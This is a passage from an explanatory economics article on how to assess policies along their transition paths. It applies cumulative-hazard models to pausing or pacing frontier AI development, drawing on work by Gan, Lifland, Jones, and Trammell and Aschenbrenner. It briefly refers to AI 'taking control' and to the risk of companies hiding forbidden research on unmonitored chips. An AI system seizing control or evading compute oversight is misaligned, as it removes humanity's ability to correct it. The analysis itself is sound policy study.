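An end-state comparison uses only the bottom row, so it cannot rank the three reforms. Conesa and Krueger found that a newborn would rather enter an economy without the pension system, but that a majority of current voters would lose during the transition and so would vote to keep it. Opposition to removing the system was stronger when people faced uncertain earnings, because it partly insures them against low earnings over their working lives. Cooley and Soares found similarly, in a different model, that people would not choose to abandon public pensions even though welfare would be higher without them.

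Neither answer is wrong, because they concern different people. Someone who compares steady states gives full weight to people who will live under the new system and none to those who live through the transition. Conesa and Krueger's voters count the people living through the transition and ignore everyone not yet born. Calculating the path can't settle how much each group should count, so anyone assessing a slow reform has to decide that.

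### What Chinese imports can teach

All the paths so far depend on assumptions about how fast people and firms adjust, but economists can also observe adjustment in a real episode. In 2013, David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson studied how competition from Chinese imports affected different regions of the United States. In theory, a country that gains from cheaper imports can compensate the workers who lose their jobs. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, cite the 2013 study as evidence that such compensation mostly does not happen on its own.

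By comparing regions that faced a lot of new competition with regions that faced little, economists can see how long jobs and wages stay low in the places that were hit. These losses can be hidden in a national average. But economists cannot tell from this comparison alone whether the whole country gained, because it does not capture anything that affects all regions equally, such as lower shop prices.

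The number of years that adjustment to import competition took is also a weak guide to how long adjustment to AI might take, because import competition fell mainly on factory towns, while AI may affect office workers in every city at once. We also can't learn how likely a much worse outcome was by studying an episode that a country lived through.

### Paths for AI until 2030

Korinek and colleagues, writing for the AI developer Anthropic, model the US economy month by month up to 2030. They separate cognitive occupations, such as management, professional, sales and office jobs, from all others. About 62% of workers are in cognitive occupations. In the model, as AI takes over some of the tasks in these occupations, some workers lose their jobs and have to look for new ones, often in occupations they don't know.

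There are three scenarios. In the modest one, AI makes GDP 1.6% larger in 2030 than it would otherwise be and hardly affects unemployment. In the substantial one, GDP is 8.3% larger and 4.5% of cognitive workers are unemployed, compared with 2.9% in normal times. In the extreme one, AI does about half the work that cognitive workers did in 2025, nearly all of it without a person's help, and creates no new tasks for people. Output is then growing by 15.4% a year, and 17.9% of cognitive workers are unemployed.

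An end-state comparison in the same model would not show this unemployment. Once everyone has adjusted, all workers earn the same wage, which is usually higher than it would have been without AI. Unemployment returns to its normal 3.8% of the labour force, because Korinek and colleagues built the model so that AI has no lasting effect on it. But in the extreme scenario, unemployment is 11.9% in 2030. The highest annual rate was just under 10% after the financial crisis and about 8% during the Covid-19 recession.

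The path of wages depends on how quickly firms can add capital, such as data centres. Automation makes firms want more capital, and while it is scarce, its owners collect much of the gain. In the extreme scenario, the average wage in 2030 is 9.7% higher than it would have been without AI. With the same AI, the gain would be 30.1% if the supply of capital had fully adjusted by then, but the average wage would be 9.2% lower than without AI if capital responded much less than Korinek and colleagues assume.

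Averages also hide a split between the two groups. Cognitive workers earn 11.5% less than they would have without AI, and everyone else earns 33.6% more. How the cognitive workers' loss divides between lower pay and lost jobs depends on how fast wages move:

| How fast cognitive wages adjust (extreme scenario, 2030) | Cognitive wage compared with no AI | Cognitive unemployment |
|---|---|---|
| At once | −42.2% | 2.6% |
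| Half of the gap each year | −11.5% | 17.9% |
| Half of the gap in about seven years | +2.8% | 24.0% |

Whether a slower path would be kinder is a further question, because it can lower peak unemployment without reducing the total pay workers lose. Suppose a fifth of cognitive workers have to change occupation, and each needs a year to find a new job. If the moves are spread evenly over four years, 5% of cognitive workers are out of work at any moment. If they are spread over ten years, 2% are. Each worker who changes occupation still loses a year's pay, so the total loss is the same.

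Slowing down reduces the total only if having many people looking for work at once makes the search longer for everyone. Korinek and colleagues think this is likely, and they assume that changing occupation is harder in the more extreme scenarios. But they acknowledge that nobody can estimate the effect precisely, because AI has not yet displaced enough workers. The economic case for a slower path depends heavily on the size of this effect.

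The gains in the extreme scenario are large enough to compensate the losers. Korinek and colleagues calculate that transfers of about 9% of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare together, would restore cognitive workers' income and still leave everyone else more than 20% better off. A comparison of end states would not show that a government might need such a programme, or might need it by 2030.

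Korinek and colleagues present these scenarios as illustrations and attach no probabilities to them. The paths also stop in 2030, before the economy has settled, so they do not yield a single welfare figure like those in the trade studies. In the scenarios, displaced workers who find a job in the other group immediately earn its full wage, which probably understates their losses. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* lists objections from economists who reviewed a draft. Some doubted that the exposed occupations would shrink at all, and some regarded the extreme scenario as more of a thought experiment.

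A government also cannot simply wait to see which scenario it is in. All three start from the same measurements in mid-2026 and diverge almost entirely after 2027. Korinek told Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) that the next year or two will show how fast AI's abilities and use are growing. Work on a policy that takes two years to prepare would have to start before that evidence was available.

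### Every path arrives

In these studies, comparing steady states made one reform look two-thirds better than it was and another look almost fifteen times less valuable than it was. It could even make a gain look like a loss. The size and direction of the error depend on whether the costs or the benefits come first and on how long they last, so an assessor cannot correct for the missing years with a standard discount or bonus.

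All of these errors arise in models where nothing irreversible can go wrong. The trade, tax and pension models always reach the new steady state, however painful the first years are, and Korinek and colleagues list catastrophic risks among what they leave out. In the simplified formula, a bad start lowers the average gain, but the final change L is still certain. If that change might never come, L has to be weighted by its probability, which depends on the path.

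## Adding the risk of catastrophe to the calculation

The probability of ever reaching an end state depends on the risk of catastrophe in each month on the way. The usual measure of this risk is the hazard, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that it has not happened yet. A catastrophe here means any irreversible loss.

Adding up the hazard over a period gives the cumulative hazard, H, and the chance of getting through the period is e^(−H). A hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 0.12, so the chance of survival is e^(−0.12), or 88.7%, and the chance of catastrophe is 11.3%. That is a little less than 12% because the later months are dangerous only if the world has survived the earlier ones. The gap between H and the chance of catastrophe widens as H grows. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) gives the example of a 75% chance of catastrophe,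 which corresponds to an H of about 1.39. Economists prefer H because hazards from different months and sources can be added together, unlike probabilities.

### A value for the whole path

Let T be the length of the adjustment period, r the discount rate, and V the value of reaching the end state and living in it from then on. The value of a policy is then

discounted benefits along the path + e^(−rT) × e^(−H) × V

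The benefits along the path are everything people gain or lose before T, with each month weighted by the discount factor and by the chance that no catastrophe has happened yet. The factor e^(−rT) reduces V to account for the wait, and e^(−H) reduces it further to account for the chance that a catastrophe happens first. The formula counts the value of the world after a catastrophe as zero. An end-state comparison is still useful because it supplies V. The assessor calculates the whole sum for both the policy and the baseline path, then compares the two.

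The two factors give a short transition very different weights. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the first 18 months hold about 4% of the present value of a constant benefit that lasts forever, so a policy that wiped out every benefit in those months would lose only that much. If discounting were the only factor, ignoring those months would risk only a small error. But the hazard in those months also reduces the expected value of everything after them, by 9.5% if H is 0.10, whatever the discount rate.

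Suppose a government drops a rule that companies must test AI models before releasing them. Once everyone has adjusted, the economy is slightly more productive, and V is 105 instead of 100. But customers and insurers need 18 months to learn which models they can trust, and during that time the hazard is 0.5% a month instead of 0.1%. After that, the world is equally safe with or without the rule.

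| | Keep the rule | Drop the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the end state (V) | 100 | 105 |
| Hazard per month | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| Cumulative hazard over 18 months (H) | 0.018 | 0.090 |
| Chance of reaching the end state | 98.2% | 91.4% |
| V × chance of reaching it | 98.2 | 96.0 |

Dropping the rule scores higher on the end state alone, by 105 to 100. With survival included, keeping it scores higher, by 98.2 to 96.0. These figures leave out the benefits during the transition and the factor e^(−rT), which is the same in both columns. At a 3% discount rate, an end state worth 100 yields 3 a year, so 18 months of it are not worth much. The benefits during the transition would have to be about 55% higher without the rule to make up the difference.

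Leaving those benefits aside, dropping the rule is worthwhile only if the extra cumulative hazard is below ln 1.05, or about 0.049. In the example it is 0.072. The government could accept a hazard of up to about 0.37% a month, but not 0.5%. The break-even figure depends only on the extra hazard, so someone who puts the baseline hazard at 1% a month and expects it to rise to 1.4% would also keep the rule.

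### A danger that never ends

Sometimes the danger lies in the end state rather than the path. Suppose a policy leads quickly and safely to an end state with a permanent hazard of 0.2% a year. This hazard works like an addition to the discount rate, because it makes each later year a little less likely to happen. With discounting at 2% a year, a constant benefit of 1 a year is worth 50 (1/0.02) in a safe world and about 45.5 (1/0.022) in a world with the hazard. The hazard therefore cuts V by about 9%.

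A cumulative path hazard of 0.095, or about 0.5% a month for 18 months, would do the same damage. An assessor who looked only at the transition would miss the permanent danger, but an end-state comparison would reveal it if V includes the hazard.

The discount rate matters a great deal here. The same permanent hazard cuts V by about 5% at a discount rate of 4% and by 29% at a rate of 0.5%. Without discounting, the hazard outweighs everything else, because a world that faces it forever will eventually suffer the catastrophe.

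In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that across a range of assumptions, high risk to humanity makes efforts to reduce it much less valuable, because a world saved today may well be lost later. People who believe the risks are high usually think that reducing them is enormously important. In the formula, a permanent hazard of 2% a year halves V when the discount rate is 2%, so making the next 18 months safer saves half as much. This would not change the decision about the testing rule, because both end states would lose half their value. It does matter when people have to give something up now for safety, for example by waiting longer for new medicines.

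### State risk and step risk

Many proposals for frontier AI would change how fast developers move, so an assessor has to know how H depends on speed. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risk from step risk. State risk accrues for as long as the world stays in a given condition. The risk of an asteroid strike, for example, grows with every year that nobody can deflect one. Step risk comes from moving from one condition to the next, however long the move takes. Toby Ord and some other authors call it transition risk.

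Frontier AI plausibly involves both state risk and step risk. As Gan describes it, a model in use is a state risk because it has more chances to do harm the longer people use it. Training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows is a step risk. Slowing down adds months of state risk and leaves step risk unchanged. A pause stops step risk while it lasts, but state risk continues.

Suppose the step risk of reaching the next generation of AI totals 0.10, and state risk is 0.01 a month. If the move takes 18 months, H is 0.18 + 0.10, or 0.28. If it takes 30 months, H is 0.30 + 0.10, or 0.40. On these assumptions, going slower raises the chance of catastrophe from 24% to 33%.

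People who want to slow AI development usually expect researchers to use the extra time to make AI safer. Suppose the researchers' work steadily reduces both kinds of risk, and developers progress at an even pace.

| Both risks halve | H if the move takes 18 months | H if it takes 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.280 | 0.400 |
| Every 12 months | 0.174 | 0.190 |
| Every 6 months | 0.118 | 0.112 |

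Safety learning makes either schedule safer, but the slower one becomes the better choice only if learning is fast enough. When the risks halve every 12 months, the slower schedule lowers step risk by about 0.015, because developers take more of their steps after safety has improved, but it adds about 0.031 of state risk. When the risks halve every six months, the additional months are much safer, and the reduction in step risk is larger than the added state risk. The two effects are equal at a halving time of just under eight months.

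The table assumes that researchers learn equally fast on both schedules. If they learn mainly by studying new models, slower progress would also slow their learning. If developers moved staff and compute from building models to safety work, learning would speed up. Gan points out that nobody has measured how much protection a month of safety research provides, and builds a model of pacing rules around that unknown.

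*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) studies one large step, the deployment of a superintelligent system that could protect humanity from other dangers. The chance of a good outcome is the chance that humanity survives until deployment multiplied by the chance that deployment goes well. Waiting helps as long as the chance that deployment goes well grows by a larger percentage each year than the chance of surviving until then shrinks. If deployment risk falls by 10% a year and the risk from other dangers is 0.1% a year, it is best to wait until deployment risk is down to about 1%.

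Binder adds that a government may care mostly about its own survival. If it estimates a 1% annual risk to that survival, then under the same rule it would deploy once the deployment risk falls to about 9%. Publishing a safety technique that cuts this risk from 12% to 8% could then make everyone less safe, because the government would stop waiting.

### When faster progress lowers the total

Economists have asked the same question about technology as a whole. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with a world in which the hazard depends only on the level of technology. New technologies can raise it, as nuclear weapons did, or lower it, as vaccines do. The world passes through every level once, so cumulative hazard is the hazard at each level multiplied by the time spent there. If A is the level of technology, δ(A) the hazard at that level, and dA/dt the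 speed of progress, then

H = ∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

Speed appears only in the denominator, so faster progress lowers H. Suppose technology has to pass through three 20-year stages before the world becomes safe, with hazards of 0.1%, 0.5% and 0.1% a year. H is 0.02 + 0.10 + 0.02, or 0.14. If progress is twice as fast, each stage lasts ten years and H is 0.07.

People living through the acceleration might easily think it had made the world more dangerous. Over the first 20 years, H rises from 0.02 to 0.06, because the dangerous middle stage arrives sooner. In conference slides, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) note that concern for the short term can therefore be a reason to slow down, while concern for long-run survival favors speeding up.

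Avoiding catastrophe depends on the world eventually becoming safe. If the hazard never falls towards zero, catastrophe is certain at almost any speed of progress. Catastrophe is also certain if progress stops at a dangerous level, even if further progress would have made the world safe.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect advanced technology to become safer because safety is a luxury. In their main model, a planner decides each year how much consumption to give up to reduce the hazard. A poor society gains a lot from extra consumption, so it accepts dangerous technologies as they arrive. As it grows richer, it gains less from consuming more and has a more valuable future to protect, so it gives up a growing share of its consumption for safety. The hazard first rises and then falls, a pattern they call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the similar pattern economists have described for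 pollution.

This gives humanity a chance of surviving in the long run only if the value of extra consumption falls quickly as people grow richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate this case with a simulation where the hazard is about 0.1% a year today and begins to fall in about 25 years. The chance of long-run survival is about 65%. Jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by only about 0.7 percentage points, because the total hazard over the skipped years is about 0.011.

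Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a case in which acceleration is harmful. Suppose the hazard starts at 5% a year and rises in proportion to technology, but safety measures divide it by the square of (1 + t), where t is the number of years from now. The safety measures improve on this timetable however fast technology grows. If technology grows in proportion to the square root of (1 + t), H totals 0.10. If it grows in proportion to (1 + t) to the power of 0.8, H totals 0.25. If it grows in proportion to (1 + t) or faster, H has no limit and catastrophe is certain.

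The planner in the main model avoids this by tightening safety whenever technology makes it necessary, but real governments may not. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite Shulman and Thornley, who argue that actual policy is far from the best response to these risks. In a lecture published by the Australian Treasury (2026), Andrew Leigh discusses two reasons to expect too little spending on safety: much of the benefit goes to future generations, and every country shares in it whether or not it pays.

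Step risk changes the result again. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rise with the speed of progress raised to a power, ζ. Doubling the speed then multiplies the hazard by 2^ζ but halves the time it lasts, so the total hazard is multiplied by 2^(ζ−1). If ζ is 1, as in Bostrom's step risk, speed doesn't affect the total. If ζ is 2, perhaps because hurried developers make more mistakes, doubling the speed doubles the total.

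When both kinds of risk are present, the safest speed can lie between the fastest and the slowest. In the earlier example without safety learning, with a state risk of 0.01 a month, a step risk of 0.10 at the 18-month pace and a ζ of 2, H is 0.29 if the move takes nine months, 0.27 at about 13 months, 0.28 at 18 and 0.36 at 30. In the latest version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

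The result applies less to AI policy than supporters of rapid AI development might hope, because it concerns speeding up all technology together. A rule for frontier AI slows one technology and leaves work on vaccines or disease monitoring free to continue. Trammell and Aschenbrenner also warn that they have not made a case against regulating risky technologies, since one of the main benefits of growth in their model is that strict regulation comes sooner. The result does mean that an assessor who assumes slower is safer has to explain how the extra time lowers the hazard.

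### How much risk a better end state can justify

The testing rule was worth keeping because dropping it raised V by only 5%. Supporters of AI often expect it to raise V by far more. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), Stanford economist Charles Jones examined how much risk such gains could justify. In his first model, using advanced AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and carries an annual hazard of δ. Another year of use is worthwhile if the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption, is below 0.10/δ. In the United States that value is about six, since people's choices imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000 and average consumption is about $40,000.

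If δ is 1%, the limit is ten and society should use the AI. If δ is 2%, the limit is five and society should stop at once. How long it should continue at 1% depends on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer. If it falls slowly, which economists represent by a logarithm, society should continue for 40 years, accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction for 55 times the consumption. If it falls faster, at a rate many economists consider more realistic, society should stop after four and a half years, accepting a 4% chance of extinction for 57% more consumption.

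In a second model, Jones replaces the yearly hazard with a one-time risk when AI is adopted, and calculates the highest risk worth taking. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. The columns show how quickly the value of extra consumption falls, measured by the coefficient of risk aversion, γ.

| If AI goes well, it brings | γ = 1.01 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
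| Growth of 10% a year | 35.0% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption at once | 93.4% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year and half the death rate | 57.2% | 29.0% | 26.5% |

These limits follow from V, the value of the world with AI when the world without it is worth 100. The highest acceptable risk is 1 − 100/V, so a limit of 4.9% means that V is about 105. With γ at 2, raising growth from 2% to 10% a year forever is worth about as much as dropping the testing rule was in the earlier example. Even infinite consumption raises V only to about 108, because the good that consumption can do has a ceiling.

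The gain from longer lives is not capped in this way. In the model, halving the death rate doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200 and, when γ is 2, raises V to about 141. An assessor who expects AI to produce mainly goods and services should therefore accept very little risk, while one who expects it to cure most diseases may accept a lot.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, takes the point about longer lives much further by counting only people alive now. Without superintelligence, they have about 40 years left on average. If it goes well and ends ageing, they might have 1,400. On those figures, launching it immediately would give them a longer average life than never launching it, even at a 97% risk of killing everyone. Bostrom likens the choice to risky surgery for a fatal condition.

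The result depends heavily on years far in the future. Discounting future years of life at 3% lowers the limit from 97% to about 44%. The result also depends on leaving out future generations, as Bostrom does deliberately. Jones finds that if AI does not lower death rates, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as future people are given more weight. If AI does lower death rates, the acceptable risk rises, because those future people would also live longer. Two assessors who agree on every hazard can therefore reach opposite conclusions if they include different things in V.

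Jones's later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), puts a dollar value on risk so that it can be compared with ordinary costs. From what people pay to avoid everyday dangers, he calculates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. If AI posed that risk over two decades, spending 5% of GDP a year to prevent it could be justified, depending on how well the spending worked. In most of his scenarios, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even if future generations count for nothing.

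### Where the hazard figures come from

Nobody has observed a catastrophe of this kind, so nobody can estimate its hazard from past cases, the way an insurer does for house fires. Jones says his hazards of 1% and 2% a year are "completely made up" and are only illustrations. Trammell and Aschenbrenner chose their 0.1% a year to match a figure the economist Nicholas Stern used in 2007. Gan's 75% comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and covers 18 months of AI development at full speed. That is equivalent to a hazard of about 0.92 a year, more than 900 times Stern's figure, although the two describe different periods and dangers.

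Most other figures are personal judgments. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) collect experts' "guesstimates" of the chance of human extinction this century, which range from 0% for Yann LeCun to about 50% for Geoffrey Hinton and almost 100% for Eliezer Yudkowsky. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave an average of 9% by 2100, with AI responsible for about 8 percentage points. Growiec and Prettner repeat a warning that the Metaculus figure is probably too optimistic, because forecasters would not be alive to lose points for wrongly predicting survival.

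The hazard depends on when the danger comes, which even a reliable figure of 8% by 2100 would leave out. Spread evenly over 75 years, 8% amounts to about 0.009% a month, and an 18-month transition would hardly matter. If all of it fell within two critical years, the hazard in those years would be about 0.35% a month, almost 40 times as high. Anyone assessing a policy for those two years would need to know which figure is closer to the truth.

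An assessor also needs to know how much the policy would change the hazard, which forecasts of extinction rarely cover. The starting level of risk then matters more than it did for the testing rule, where the extra hazard was known. Suppose two people agree that a safety rule would cut cumulative hazard by a fifth. If one of them puts the chance of catastrophe without the rule at 8%, that person should accept an end state worth up to 1.7% less in exchange for the rule. If the other puts it at 75%, the acceptable loss rises to 24%.

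## Assessing a pause or slowdown in frontier AI development

Suppose developers stop training stronger models for a year, then build the same models under the same rules. The same end state arrives a year late, so anyone who compares only end states will see a loss and no benefit. At a discount rate of 3%, the delay loses at most about 3% of the end state's value. The pause can only help by lowering the cumulative hazard along the way, and a reduction of just over 0.03 would offset that loss.

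In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "pacing" AI development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote *How to pace the US frontier* for the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 75% estimate of catastrophe. They take pacing to mean moderating when developers reach a given level of capability, and they set out four options for the United States.

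| Option | Example | What someone has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | All compute serves customers | That no compute trains or improves models |
| Minimum compute shares | At least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research, with the safety work published | How each company uses its compute |
| Older models for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Which models help with the research |
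| Cap on risk | Less than 1% existential risk per company per month | The risk itself |

They would start with the pause, as a stopgap that needs almost no preparation, and then move to one of the two middle options. In August they considered the cap on risk the ideal option. By November, Westover (2026) was arguing on the same group's blog, in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, against a similar policy that requires developers to convince auditors that each model is safe. Nobody knows how to make that case for a model capable of serious harm, so Westover expects auditors to approve dangerous models under pressure.

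Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants a slowdown but not a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train, test and guard their models, and that slower progress gives them time to do this well. But he calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the technology has great benefits, and he believes it can be developed safely. In an essay two months earlier, he proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, having democratic governments and industry jointly control the pace of development, and coordinating with China on safety while keeping export controls.

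Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, answers that this would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China. Lifland would rather stop AI research and development soon and use the time to negotiate an international agreement. Much of their disagreement is about how much a month of research improves safety.

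### The baseline path

Assessing what a pause would change requires a path without one for comparison. Gan builds such a path in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* from the AI Futures Project's example. It begins when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends 18 months later with AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Members of the group expect the starting point between 2027 and 2030 in their median forecasts. Throughout, the lab devotes 50% of its compute to making models more capable, 45% to customers and 5% to safety.

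On this path, the lab's compute doubles every six months, so it has eight times as much after 18 months. Research speed rises with the square root of compute, so the extra compute makes research about 2.8 times as fast, and better models speed it up another tenfold. Safety knowledge also accumulates, but the danger grows faster. The monthly hazard rises from 0.0047 to 1.20, and three quarters of the cumulative hazard falls in the last three months. An assessor who assumed the danger was spread evenly over the path would badly misjudge when a pause is useful.

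In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues see empirical support for rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but the tenfold speed-up and the split of compute are only illustrative assumptions.

### Before the pause starts

After a pause is announced, developers can keep working until it starts, and they have a reason to hurry. Suppose a government announces in month 6 of Gan's path that a pause will begin in month 9. If the lab shifts compute from customers to research, raising research's share from 50% to 90%, its research goes about a third faster. The lab then makes roughly four months of progress in three, and a more dangerous model is already in use when the pause begins.

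A pause without notice avoids the rush, but a government that has made no preparations may be unable to enforce anything but a full stop. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) argues that nearly every limit short of switching off the chips depends on auditors who can verify how companies use their compute. Without such auditors, a company could do forbidden research on unmonitored chips. Lifland and colleagues therefore recommend trying out all four options in advance, beginning with a minimum safety share of 5–20%.

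Preparation also takes time, and a pause can come too late. In Gan's model, the net effect of an extra month is

hazard saved = m × A − w

where m is the fraction by which a month of safety research lowers all later hazard, A is the hazard still ahead, and w is the hazard of keeping the current model in use for another month. At the start of the path, with the usual safety effort, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. As the months pass, A shrinks and w grows. After month 15.9, another month of waiting adds more danger than it removes, because the model in use is already dangerous and little development remains for new knowledge to protect.

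### During the pause

Only state risk continues during a pause, and how quickly safety knowledge reduces it depends on how the lab uses its compute. If the lab uses all of it to serve customers, as in the simplest version of the first option, most safety research stops too. Gan assumes that the lab would still learn about safety at half its usual speed by studying models in use. If the lab instead moves its research compute into safety, it learns 2.16 times as fast as usual. This choice can matter as much as the length of the pause.

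Developers abroad would keep working during a US pause. Lifland and colleagues put the US lead over China at four to eight months, but estimate that China would need about a year to catch up if US companies halted, because Chinese developers would no longer have new American models to learn from. Gan's limit on delay comes from that one-year estimate. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the limit matters less than it seems, since the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China.

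A slowdown adds more time to some parts of the path than to others. It also requires a large cut in research compute. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) give the example of a company that reduces the share of its compute devoted to capability research from 64% to 19%. If research speed is proportional to the square root of compute, this 70% cut slows research by only about 45%. They estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the period of explosive AI progress by about a year, which they think is most likely too little to prevent AI from taking control.

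Gan's version of minimum compute shares also gains a year by limiting capability research to 7.7% of compute. By Gan's formulas, about 11 of those 12 extra months come in the lower half of the capability range and less than one in the upper half, where most of the danger is. Lifland and colleagues criticise fixed shares for this reason. They would rather have the extra time later, when stronger models can help with safety research.

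Pausing early also has an advantage, though, because anything researchers learn early protects every later model. Gan compares early and late starts for a 12-month pause in which research compute moves to safety and development then continues at its original pace. If safety research is equally productive throughout and its results stay useful, pausing at the very start is best and cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. If safety research becomes three times as productive by the end and half of early knowledge loses its value, the best start moves to month 9.2. Even then, waiting lowers the remaining risk only from 30% to 27%. In this model, a government unsure about the timing would therefore lose little by pausing early.

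### The restart

The best-known objection to a pause is that factories keep making chips and researchers keep having ideas while it lasts, so capability jumps when the pause ends and developers use both at once. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) describes halting and then resuming in a worse position as a "blunder". Lifland and colleagues fear such a jump most with international agreements, which could last for years and, if they collapse, leave a great deal of compute available for a very fast takeoff.

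The evidence is indirect, because nobody has yet observed the end of an industry-wide pause. But the objection is hard to dismiss, because the compute used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. In a 12-month pause at the start of Gan's path, compute quadruples, so research resumes at twice its former speed. Development that would have taken 18 months then takes about 11.

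| A 12-month pause at the start | Time from restart to the final model | Final model arrives late by |
|---|---|---|
| Compute does not grow during the pause | 18 months | 12 months |
| Compute grows, and developers may use all they want | 11.2 months | 5.2 months |
| Compute grows, and a rule limits research to an eighth of it | 18 months | 12 months |

In the second row, developers make up more than half of the time lost to the pause. This calculation includes only chips, so any ideas researchers saved up would make the jump bigger.

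A pause followed by a fast restart can lower the risk of catastrophe. In Gan's model, even if safety research achieves nothing, this pause adds 0.028 to cumulative hazard while the lab waits but reduces it by 0.201 afterwards, because the world spends less time with each dangerous model before the danger ends. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 70%. The same kind of pause raises the risk if it begins after month 12.8.

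This favourable result assumes that speed does not affect step risk. If doubling the pace doubled the step risk of each advance, the fast restart would add about 0.29 of step hazard, and the pause would raise the chance of catastrophe to about 78%. An assessor should therefore not count on the pause to reduce risk.

The usual reply to the objection is that a regulator can limit how quickly labs put the accumulated compute to use. After a year's growth, an eighth of the lab's compute equals half of what it had before. A rule that limited research to an eighth of compute at the restart, and kept that share fixed, would reproduce the original pace exactly, as in the third row. The rest could serve customers or go to safety research. Developers could still use ideas they had saved up, so a regulator would also have to measure capability and adjust the share.

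Rationing works only if someone is still in charge when the pause ends. A US regulator that planned the restart could enforce a ration. If an agreement between governments breaks down, nobody is left to enforce one, and a jump would be most dangerous then. Lifland and colleagues have proposed mutually assured destruction of compute for that case.

### The point reached afterwards

After the restart, the lab eventually reaches the same final model it would have built without the pause. Whether the pause was worthwhile depends mainly on how much safety knowledge the lab has by then. Gan asks how much safety knowledge the lab would need to keep the hazard in every month at or below a ceiling while also reaching every level of capability no more than 12 months late.

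The ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6% each. Without any safety knowledge, having the final model in use would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. Safety research would have to halve the hazard 5.8 times to reach the ceiling. If the lab put all its compute into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the whole reduction would take about 17 months. The lab has 30 months: the 18 that development takes at full speed plus the 12 that the deadline allows.

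The lab may have less spare time than this suggests, because it also has to build the model, and safety research may be less productive than Gan's central case assumes. At 57% of that productivity, the halvings alone would take all 30 months, and below that level no rule would allow both promises to be kept.

Gan's main policy is to learn first and then repeat the original development path. For the first 12 months, the lab devotes all its compute to safety research. From month 12 to month 30, it repeats the full-speed path with an eighth of its compute and devotes the rest to safety. This policy fulfills both promises as long as safety research is at least 69% as productive as in the central case. At exactly 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the central case. Between 57% and 69%, it is unknown whether any policy would work.

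Cheaper versions need safety research to be more productive.

| Months of safety research first | Compute for safety while development repeats | Lowest productivity that keeps both promises | Chance of catastrophe in the central case | Services customers lose over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 87.5% | 0.69 | 2% | 13% |
| 7.5 | 40.1% | 1.00 | 8% | 4.1% |
| 12 | 5% | 1.08 | 9% | 4.7% |

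In the first row, customers receive nothing for 30 months. Gan assumes that compute keeps doubling regardless, but a company with no paying customers would struggle to buy the chips needed for the second phase. The second row is more commercially plausible, since customers keep about 39% of compute once development resumes.

These numbers follow from the AI Futures Project's judgments, not from data. The group supplied the 18 months, the 75%, the year that a rival would need to catch up, and a guess that strict regulation could reduce the risk to 40%. Gan used that guess to work out the productivity of safety research, by treating the regulation as a 12-month pause and finding the rate of learning that would bring 75% down to 40%. The calculation assumes that safety research works, so it cannot be evidence that it does.

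A lower estimate of the risk reduces the time needed, but less than proportionally. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were 25% and the ceiling and productivity stayed the same, the final model's hazard would be about 12 times the ceiling. Bringing it down to the ceiling would still take 3.6 halvings, or about ten and a half months with all compute devoted to safety.

The ceiling also gives less protection than it seems to. If the hazard stayed at 0.0492 a month for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77%. The policies in the table do far better only because the hazard is well below the ceiling most of the time.

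### Safety research without a delay

A pause combines a delay with a shift of compute into safety research, and a government could order the shift without the delay. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines this option in the same scenario. The lab takes the extra safety compute from customers and leaves capability research its usual share, so every model arrives on its original date. Customers lose services worth 11.5% of what they would have received during the 18 months, or about two months' worth.

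If the lab spends the extra compute early, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. If the starting risk is 25%, it falls to 14%. In both cases, cumulative hazard drops by almost half without giving a rival any extra time to catch up. Spending early works better because knowledge gained early reduces risk over more of the path, and because customers lose less when models are weaker and compute is scarcer.

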